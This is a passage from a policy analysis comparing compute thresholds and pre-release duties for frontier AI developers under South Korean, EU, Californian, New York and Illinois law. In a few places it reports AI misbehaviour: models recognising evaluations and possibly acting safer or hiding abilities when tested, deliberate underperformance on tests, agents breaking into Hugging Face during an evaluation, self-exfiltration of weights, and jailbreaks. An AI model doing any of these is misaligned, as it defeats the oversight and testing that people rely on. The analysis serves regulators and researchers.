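A law aimed at the company can also avoid defining what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, so a law that requires a report for each new model must specify how large an adjustment makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found, and file a separate report before any decision likely to increase them substantially.

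A developer might divide its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. But courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, as the common-control tests in banking law do, and evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. New York's affiliate clause similarly counts the revenue of related companies together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have a weaker answer to the other objection. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, a company far below the spending threshold could produce a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but concede that they have no very good answer for everyone else. A compute threshold has the same gap, so the objection gives little reason to prefer either threshold. It is a stronger argument for something like the EU's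 power to designate individual models.

Spending is also a proxy, and accountants could argue about which salaries and chips count as research on general-purpose models, much as engineers argue about synthetic data. These arguments would probably decide fewer cases, because Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and a leading developer building several should be well above the limit. An unusually efficient laboratory could still reach the frontier for less.

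The American statutes are hybrids. Training compute determines whether the law covers a developer and revenue determines the developer's tier, but several duties concern the whole organisation, including its internal governance and the security of its unreleased model weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a hybrid could be "a sensible, intermediate step".

### Three invented firms

Suppose three firms all do business in South Korea, the EU and the three American states. The first is a leading laboratory with $8 billion in yearly revenue. It trained its best model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $10 billion a year on AI research and development.

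The second is a start-up with 200 employees that has raised $4 billion and has no controlling owner. It used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that nearly matches the laboratory's. It spends $1.5 billion a year on research and development but had only $40 million in revenue last year.

The third is a retailer with $30 billion in revenue. It took an open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned it to answer customers' questions. The original developer had trained the model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The retailer used another 2 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune it, which it paid for from a $100 million AI budget.

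| Test | Laboratory | Start-up | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: three conditions | In, if the ministry finds a broad and serious risk | In, if the ministry finds such a risk and considers the model state-of-the-art | Unclear |
| EU: systemic risk | In by presumption | In by presumption, perhaps with simpler compliance | Out |
| California, New York and Illinois | In, upper tier | In, lower tier | Out |
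| Proposed $1 billion spending trigger | In | In | Out |

The revenue test matters most for the start-up. Its model may be nearly as dangerous as the laboratory's, but none of the three states requires it to publish a safety framework. If its revenue reaches $600 million in 2027, it will enter the upper tier in 2028, and Illinois will require yearly audits starting 90 days after it qualifies. If a large company bought control of it, the buyer's revenue would count too, so the start-up could enter the upper tier even if its own revenue did not grow.

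South Korea has no revenue test, so the start-up's low sales would not help it there. In the EU, it would probably fit the usual definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, which allows up to 249 employees and €50 million in turnover. That definition suits an ordinary small manufacturer better than a company with billions of dollars to spend on chips. The Code of Practice says simplified compliance should be possible for small and medium-sized enterprises, even when their models carry systemic risk.

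Whether American rules cover the retailer depends on how they define their terms. New York's statute adds the compute from the original training run to that from later fine-tuning, so the retailer's modified model might itself be a frontier model. But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required 10^26 operations, and the retailer has used only 0.2% of that. Its $30 billion in revenue is then irrelevant, because only a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer. In the EU, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a provider when it uses one-third of the original compute, and the retailer is far below that share. South Korea's test is based on the cumulative compute behind a system, and BSA has asked the ministry to clarify when fine-tuning brings a company under Article 32.

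### How many developers qualify

The chairs of the EU drafting group wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They thought the AI Act intended this because it defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced models. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. In the same month, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems.

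The best public count of models, by Epoch AI, fits these figures but only covers releases up to mid-2025. It lists 33 models, from 12 developers, that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the models, and the other developers included Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Three of the 12, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI, are Chinese. If those three did not offer their models in Europe, nine developers would remain, well within the chairs' range.

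Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but calls that figure speculative. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch inferred many of the totals from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could mean that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, is above the American threshold. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate at all, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 belonged on the list.

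Official registers may eventually provide better figures. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. New York's office must publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed their disclosure statements. It opened registration on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and appears not to have published a list by early December. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), neither the law nor the state's announcement names any of the companies covered.

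*紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that New York's thresholds cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others. This is plausible, but it assumes that all four have trained a model above 10^26 operations. The largest Meta model on Epoch's list was at 5.2 × 10^25 and still in training. It is easy to check a listed company's revenue, but usually not its training compute.

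### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasters expect a fixed compute threshold to cover many more models within a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections are highly uncertain. If investment in the largest training runs levelled off, there would be about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment boomed and spread to more developers, there would be about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

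In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) separately forecast a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval: 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) for the end of 2028. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

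That pattern explains why the count accelerates. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute, and those between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest used about 9%. Each model in the lower band also uses roughly a tenth as much compute, so the two bands contain similar numbers of models. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year in the top band. A threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute would catch those 15, and one at a hundredth would catch about 30 a year. The compute used for frontier models has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold falls behind by another factor of ten roughly every year and a half.

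It is hard to say whether these forecasts have held up. Epoch's list had two models above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, and it stops before the first date in either forecast. In August 2026, KPMG wrote that only a few companies and models might meet the American thresholds, though the number could rise rapidly by 2030. This sounds closer to Epoch's low scenario than its median, but KPMG gave no count and may have been cautious about models whose compute is secret. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years, which makes such forecasts harder to check.

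Both forecasts count models rather than developers, whose number may grow more slowly. Three companies produced more than half of the models on Epoch's list, and each can release several more without increasing the number of regulated developers. The forecasts also differ from the law in what they count. Epoch treats a base model and its later variants as one. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU won't regulate models available only outside the EU and may not consider video generators general-purpose. They add that companies that modify models could increase the number of regulated developers.

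A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the count steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. But a developer could not tell whether it was covered without knowing how much compute its largest competitor had used, so a regulator would have to collect that figure and publish a new threshold from time to time. South Korea's state-of-the-art condition could limit the group in a similar way without a published figure, if the ministry explained how it measures the state of the art.

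## Does a compute threshold pick out the dangerous models?

The case for compute thresholds depends on three correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because none of these correlations is perfect, but still considers it the best test available for deciding which models regulators should examine. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that compute has since become a cruder proxy.

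### The case for compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Compute also remains a useful measure for longer than a benchmark, which soon becomes too easy for new models.

Compute is fairly hard to manipulate. A developer might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable. But if it cuts training compute and keeps the same methods, it gets a weaker model, which is presumably less dangerous. Heim and Koessler regard better methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but a model that falls below the threshold because of them still escapes the law.

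Training with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and counting only the main training run. A high threshold therefore exempts most universities and small firms.

Regulators rely on developers to report how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it reviewed had an independent technical way to verify reported compute, or to confirm that a developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs. In principle, outsiders can check the figure without access to the model's design. A cloud company, for example, knows how many chips a customer used and for how long.

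### The same ability for less compute

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If a level of performance needs C₀ operations today, then after t months it needs

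C = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold 38 months ago. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP then would now take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. If it halves every 14 months, the figure is about 1.5 × 10^25. Both are rough estimates because they extend a trend that Ho and colleagues measured only up to 2023.

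Open-weight models allow a more direct check because some of their developers publish parameter and token counts as well as test results. The table uses technical reports from Meta and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Meta gives its own compute figure, and the other two figures come from the formula 6 × P × D. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores 25%. MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of subjects.

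| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51.1% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59.1% | 75.9% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 75.1% | 81.1% |

Kimi K2 used about a thirteenth of Llama's compute and did much better on both tests. The EU's threshold puts these models in the wrong order, since it presumes systemic risk only for the weakest of the three. Better pretraining probably explains only part of the difference. The newer models also had better training after the main run, and may have learned from text that stronger models wrote.

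On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

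*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figures include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving that stage out. A reply points out that "most" still allows the largest Claude models to exceed the threshold.

Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's SB 53 if at least one Claude model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. But most of the law's requirements apply only to models above that threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. California could therefore require a transparency report for one Claude model and not for another that is nearly as capable.

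McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. If the claim is right, the incident is a striking example of a model below the threshold being dangerous. But McCandlish also said Anthropic doesn't know how much compute its competitors use, so the claim needs confirmation from OpenAI.

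Reinforcement learning makes it harder to infer a model's capability from its compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares pretraining loss with scores on a capability index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text after pretraining than its o3, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902, but o3 scored higher after reinforcement learning, at 149 against 137.

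In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. The EU and California also count compute used for reinforcement learning, which now looks like the better choice but solves only part of the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a developer gets that benefit by adding 10% to its total compute, the total barely reflects it.

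### Distillation and computing after training

Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one. In 2025, DeepSeek tried two ways of improving the same open model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. One copy scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, after extensive reinforcement learning. Another copy scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model.

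The second method needed very little compute. If each example was 10,000 tokens long, a generous assumption, and the student model was trained on all of them twice, the training took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP Alibaba had used for pretraining. The student would still be far below every threshold even if the compute used to write the examples were counted. The EU does not count the compute used to train the teacher.

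A developer or user can also improve results by using more compute when running a model. In December 2024, the ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview version of o3 at two compute settings. Training compute was the same in both tests, but the model solved 75.7% of the puzzles at the lower setting and 87.5% at the higher one, which used 172 times as much compute.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none of the regimes attaches a duty to the compute used to run a model. This leaves a different gap from the one created by distillation, which produces small models that anyone with a copy can run cheaply. Getting more out of a model by running it longer means continuing to pay for chips, which a cloud company might notice.

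### Specialised models and large ordinary ones

Biological models can be dangerous at much lower levels of compute. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend much more on data quality. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the current frontier laws have no equivalent.

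The largest version of Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so training it took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Later that year, researchers used smaller Evo models to design complete virus genomes, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses infect only bacteria, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. The model's danger therefore depended more on its training data than on how much compute it used.

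Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't bring biological models under most frontier laws, which apply only to general-purpose AI. It would also catch many harmless tools. Regulators can deal with biological models more directly, for example through rules on sensitive data or on companies that synthesise DNA.

A compute threshold can also cover models that are behind the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the compute of the EU's threshold, but smaller training runs had produced better models within a year, and anyone has been able to download it since 2024. Applying frontier duties to it now would reveal little about new dangers. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold in the following months, and many of them must have been well behind the leaders.

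### Compute, capability and risk thresholds compared

Legislators could use a measure more closely tied to harm than compute is. A capability threshold applies when a model can do something specific, such as guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is based on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance that a model contributes to a thousand deaths.

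| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | What the model can do | Likelihood and severity of harm, given users, attackers and safeguards |
| When it can apply | Before training, from an estimate | Once there is a model to test, including partly trained versions | Once someone can estimate capabilities and conditions of use |
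| Who measures it | The developer; a cloud company could check | Mostly the developer, sometimes outside evaluators | The developer or a specialist assessor, relying heavily on judgement |
| Main weakness | Only loosely related to danger | Tests can miss abilities | Estimates are very uncertain |

The same model can be above one of these thresholds and below another. If a company adds a reliable block on biological questions, the risk from its model falls, but the model's underlying capability and training compute stay the same. If someone publishes the weights, others can remove the block, and the risk rises again without any new training.

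*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the three kinds of threshold have different functions and can't replace one another. Compute can identify models that need a closer look, but it should not directly determine whether a risk is acceptable. Society ultimately cares about risk, but a legal limit of one in a million would be very hard to enforce when two competent assessors' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred.

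### Why capability tests are hard to write into law

Capability thresholds look like a reasonable compromise, and the EU has considered how one might work. A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and tests of mathematics and programming, into one weighted score. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, would set the weights by finding the combination that best captures the differences between models. The regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold.

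This method would have ranked Kimi K2 above Llama 3.1, but it measures general ability, which is only an indirect indicator of danger. Because AI develops quickly, the study also recommends updating the method every six months, so a developer starting a year-long project could not know which test its model would face.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. Newer models are probably better at telling the difference. A model that can do so could behave more safely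 in tests than in real use, or hide an ability.

Even an honest test result depends on how well the tester draws out the model's abilities, so a failed test shows only that the model did not succeed under the conditions tested. A law with a threshold of 80% on the ARC Prize's puzzles would have covered the o3 preview at its expensive setting but not at its cheaper one. A statute would therefore need to specify the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and perhaps require the tester to fine-tune the model first.

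The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), which announces research by its own staff and others, treats the amount and difficulty of testing as an open question, because tests should yield useful information without being too burdensome.

Developers also run most of the tests themselves, so the incentive not to look for danger that Ball and Ramakrishnan warned of applies here too. Outside evaluators depend on developers for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of an unusually open arrangement. METR, an independent evaluator, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator could demand to see such evidence, but would need experts to judge it. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to strengthen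 its capacity for evaluation.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these criticisms and reply that compute should only be a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger fairly cheap duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing for dangerous capabilities. The test results would determine which safeguards the developer needs, and the developer could drop early precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

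Other laws already use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although a platform of that size may be fairly harmless. American environmental regulators first check whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration, and study the site in detail only if it does.

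This two-stage approach handles large, harmless models well, because testing can clear them later, but it handles dangerous models below the threshold much less well, because they never reach the second stage. The evidence from Kimi K2, distillation and the new Claude models mostly concerns dangerous models that the threshold misses.

The EU can correct both kinds of error, since developers can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. In South Korea, the two conditions besides compute can only exclude models that meet the compute threshold, so a highly dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would stay outside Article 32 regardless of test results. California also has no procedure for adding an individual model.

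A lower threshold would reduce the number of dangerous models that the rules miss. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large AI developers since June 2026, after treating 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a company's usual advice on regulation. A lower threshold would also cover more models of little concern, but if the first duties are light, testing one of those does much less harm than missing a dangerous one.

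### How each law can change its threshold

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because the same ability takes less compute. More small companies can afford to cross the threshold as chips get cheaper, which is a reason to raise it, although cheaper chips don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations any safer. Heim and Koessler add that a regulator might raise a threshold after learning that models just above it are harmless, or after society has improved its defences.

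The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the EU threshold by delegated act when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". Parliament and the member states then normally have three months to object. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons for a change but does not specify whether either should raise or lower the threshold.

Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief governments that September. In their study for the Commission, Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews with continuing expert advice. The threshold was apparently still 10^25 in early December 2026.

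McCandlish's figures make it harder to justify simply raising the threshold to 10^26. That change would remove the automatic presumption of systemic risk from most of this year's Claude models, including some at the frontier. The Commission could still designate those models individually, but it would have to identify them first.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and told the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations instead. The first are due by 1 January 2027. The threshold has stayed at 10^26 since the law took effect.

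A broader revision could make the compute threshold less important. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, recommends state safety standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If legislators applied those standards to every AI company, whether a company has safety duties would no longer depend on compute, though legislators could still reserve the most expensive duties for the largest models.

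South Korea's threshold is easier to change, because the AI Basic Act leaves the number to a presidential decree. BSA gave the figure as 10^26 in August 2026, and it does not appear to have changed since. The ministry set up its study group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations after receiving comments that it said required wider agreement or further changes to the Act and the Decree. BSA expects the group to review the compute test.

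The study group could go further than changing the threshold. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a critique from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends removing compute from Article 32 and having South Korea's AI Safety Institute test models after deployment. Such tests could reveal failures that laboratory tests miss, especially in fields such as health care and finance. But they would come too late for a model whose weights are already public, or for one that causes harm while its developer is using it internally. The government could lower the threshold to 10^25 by amending the Decree, but ITIF's proposal would need a vote in the National Assembly because the Act makes compute a criterion.

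## What must a covered developer do before it releases a model?

A covered developer must do some work before it releases a model, but the laws differ in how much of that work they specify. The EU Code of Practice sets out a detailed procedure that ends in a decision on whether to release the model. California, New York and Illinois mostly require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own rules. South Korea requires operators to manage risks and file the results with a minister, but the notice that would explain how is apparently still a draft.

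Suppose the invented laboratory with $8 billion in revenue has signed the EU Code. It begins a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March 2027, notifies the Commission the same day and plans to release the model everywhere on 1 September. The model also meets all three of South Korea's conditions. The table shows who decides the substance at each step.

| Step | South Korea | EU Code | California, New York and Illinois |
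|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Act requires a risk management system; draft notice would fill in the details | Code lists the contents | Law lists the subjects; developer writes the rules |
| Risks to consider | Life, physical safety and fundamental rights | Four named risks, plus others the developer finds | Law defines catastrophic risk |
| Tests | Guidelines give advice | Code sets standards for testing | Developer chooses |
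| Acceptable risk | No stated limit | Developer sets and justifies a limit, and must not proceed beyond it | Developer chooses |
| Safeguards | Act requires operators to reduce risks | Safeguards must withstand attack | Developer chooses |
| Model weights | No separate duty in Article 32 | Code lists security measures | Developer describes its own practices |

### Writing the safety framework

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and internal governance (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). A company could probably comply by describing a weak approach and following it.

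The duty to follow the framework gives California's law much of its force, but it also gives companies a reason to write the framework vaguely. If a company promises to halt a release when a model scores above 50% on a named test, the Attorney General can check whether it kept that promise. A promise to take suitable measures when necessary is much harder to break. The main pressure to be specific comes from customers and researchers, who can read a vague framework and complain about it.

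A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The literal wording would let a developer relax a rule in late August, release a model that the old rule would have held back, and explain the change in September. An attentive reader might notice the change sooner, because the developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model.

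The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, gives developers less discretion. In its framework, a developer must explain when it will run quick tests during training, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level of risk any of them has reached so far, and describe any influence that governments or other outsiders have on the decision to proceed.

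The Code also covers how a company assigns responsibility internally. In one accepted arrangement, a board committee has oversight, and the executive in charge of monitoring risk does not also run research or product development. California requires a framework to cover internal governance but does not require these roles to be separate.

Under the Code, the laboratory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission (by 29 March) and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The office therefore sees the framework while the model is still in training and has time to raise questions.

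South Korea's Article 32 requires a risk management system but does not prescribe a published framework. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the 2025 drafts require operators, at a minimum, to remove or reduce foreseeable risks and prepare for accidents. Until the notice is final, the laboratory must design much of the system itself.

### Deciding which risks to look for

Signatories of the EU Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen and use those scenarios to guide the tests. A scenario might describe how a small group with some laboratory training uses the model to plan an attack with a known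 pathogen.

The American states also set the substance of this step by defining which harms count. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage apply to a single incident. The model must have contributed materially to the harm by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Merely repeating information available in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, does not count.

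A model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal small sums could do $1 billion of damage without posing a catastrophic risk under California's definition, because no single incident would be large enough. A model that changed voters' beliefs through mass deception would not fit that definition either, but the EU Code covers this as harmful manipulation.

South Korea's definition of risk has changed between drafts. In September 2025, according to Bae, Kim & Lee, risk meant the possibility that use of an AI system would infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, and it included only technically foreseeable cases. In the draft BSA discussed in August 2026, risk meant the likelihood and severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights at any stage of the AI's lifecycle.

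BSA points out that fundamental rights in the South Korean constitution include equality, privacy, free expression, property and the choice of an occupation. A full assessment could therefore be much wider than one in California. BSA also warns that the draft's incident reporting rules could discourage thorough assessment. The draft treats a risk that materialises as a safety incident, so a company might list fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. BSA proposes a severity threshold for incidents, which would reduce that incentive without narrowing the assessment.

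### Testing for dangerous capabilities

California requires the laboratory to explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities, but the statute does not specify a test or set a minimum standard. According to Baker Botts, South Korea's draft guidelines included good practices for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what they can make it do. The guidelines are advisory, so an operator could use other methods.

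The EU Code addresses several weaknesses in capability tests. Testers must draw out at least as much ability as a realistic attacker could, for example by fine-tuning the model, giving it tools or letting it run longer. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, the company should give them the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do.

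For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time to prepare, run and analyse an evaluation. To release a model on 1 September, the laboratory would have to start by about 4 August. If the results were bad, it would need to add safeguards and assess the model again, so starting in June would be safer.

Signatories also run quicker tests during development, at points they choose and justify. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU Code, gives an example. The developer would test each time "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubled. It would also test after each later stage of training and before giving the model new tools or giving more teams access to it. A new model with five times the effective compute of the laboratory's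 last one would pass two of these doublings during training.

The Code also normally requires independent outside evaluators. A company may do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. California requires only that a large developer describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they took part, so it seems a developer could lawfully report that it used none. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, which later sections cover.

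A second exception spares developers from repeating the work for minor models. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than an already assessed model on relevant benchmarks and the company has no reason to expect new dangers. The laboratory could use this exception to release a smaller, cheaper version of its September model without the outside evaluation.

### From a test result to a decision

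The EU Code requires signatories to define their own risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and to explain why their way of using those tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The Code does not set the acceptable level itself. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case a test missed something or a safeguard fails.

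In practice, a framework built this way consists largely of if-then rules. The August 2025 version of METR's template has one for cyberattacks:

- **Threshold:** the model could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself for no more than it would cost to employ human experts.
- **Test:** with its abilities fully drawn out, the model solves hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, with 50% reliability.
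- **Safeguards:** before developing such a model, the company must secure its weights against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

METR does not present the template as its own recommendation, and it says the safeguards may not be sufficient for this tier. In the example, one of the safeguards must be in place before the model exists, so the company has to forecast whether a training run will cross the threshold.

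Suppose the laboratory adopted this rule and its model solved 44% of the eight-hour challenges in August. That is below the threshold, but better tools or a few more weeks of training might add six percentage points. The Code's safety margin is meant for this kind of doubt, so the laboratory should probably apply the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic did something similar when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, a model needed stricter safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one test, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model's help. Anthropic had not established that the model was above the threshold but could not rule it out, so it added classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers, and tightened security around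 the model's weights.

### Safeguards and the security of the weights

The Code requires safeguards to withstand attempts to defeat them. An attacker might write a prompt that gets around the model's refusals (a jailbreak) or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Safeguards must also suit the form of release, since a filter on the laboratory's servers does not cover copies of the model that people download and run themselves. The Code's examples of safeguards include removing dangerous material from training data and giving vetted users access first.

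In California, a large developer must describe how it applies safeguards in response to its assessments and then do what it described. South Korea's Article 32 is stricter as written, because it requires an operator to reduce the risks it has identified, regardless of the operator's own policy. But it doesn't state an acceptable level of risk, so an operator can't easily tell when it has done enough.

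Most of these safeguards are useless if someone steals the weights, since the thief can run the model without them. The Code requires each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop. These must at least include employees who turn against the company and outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A national intelligence service would be better equipped than these groups, and is covered only if the company counts it among its "other expected threat actors", as a leading laboratory probably should.

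The Code then lists measures such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, background checks on staff, and isolation to stop a model from copying itself to outside systems. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, and it ends when the company publishes the weights. California requires only that a large developer describe and follow its security practices for unreleased weights.

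### What the public sees and what officials see

The laboratory needs a transparency report for California and a "Model Report" for the EU by 1 September. The table lists the main documents and who gets them.

| Document | Recipient | When | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
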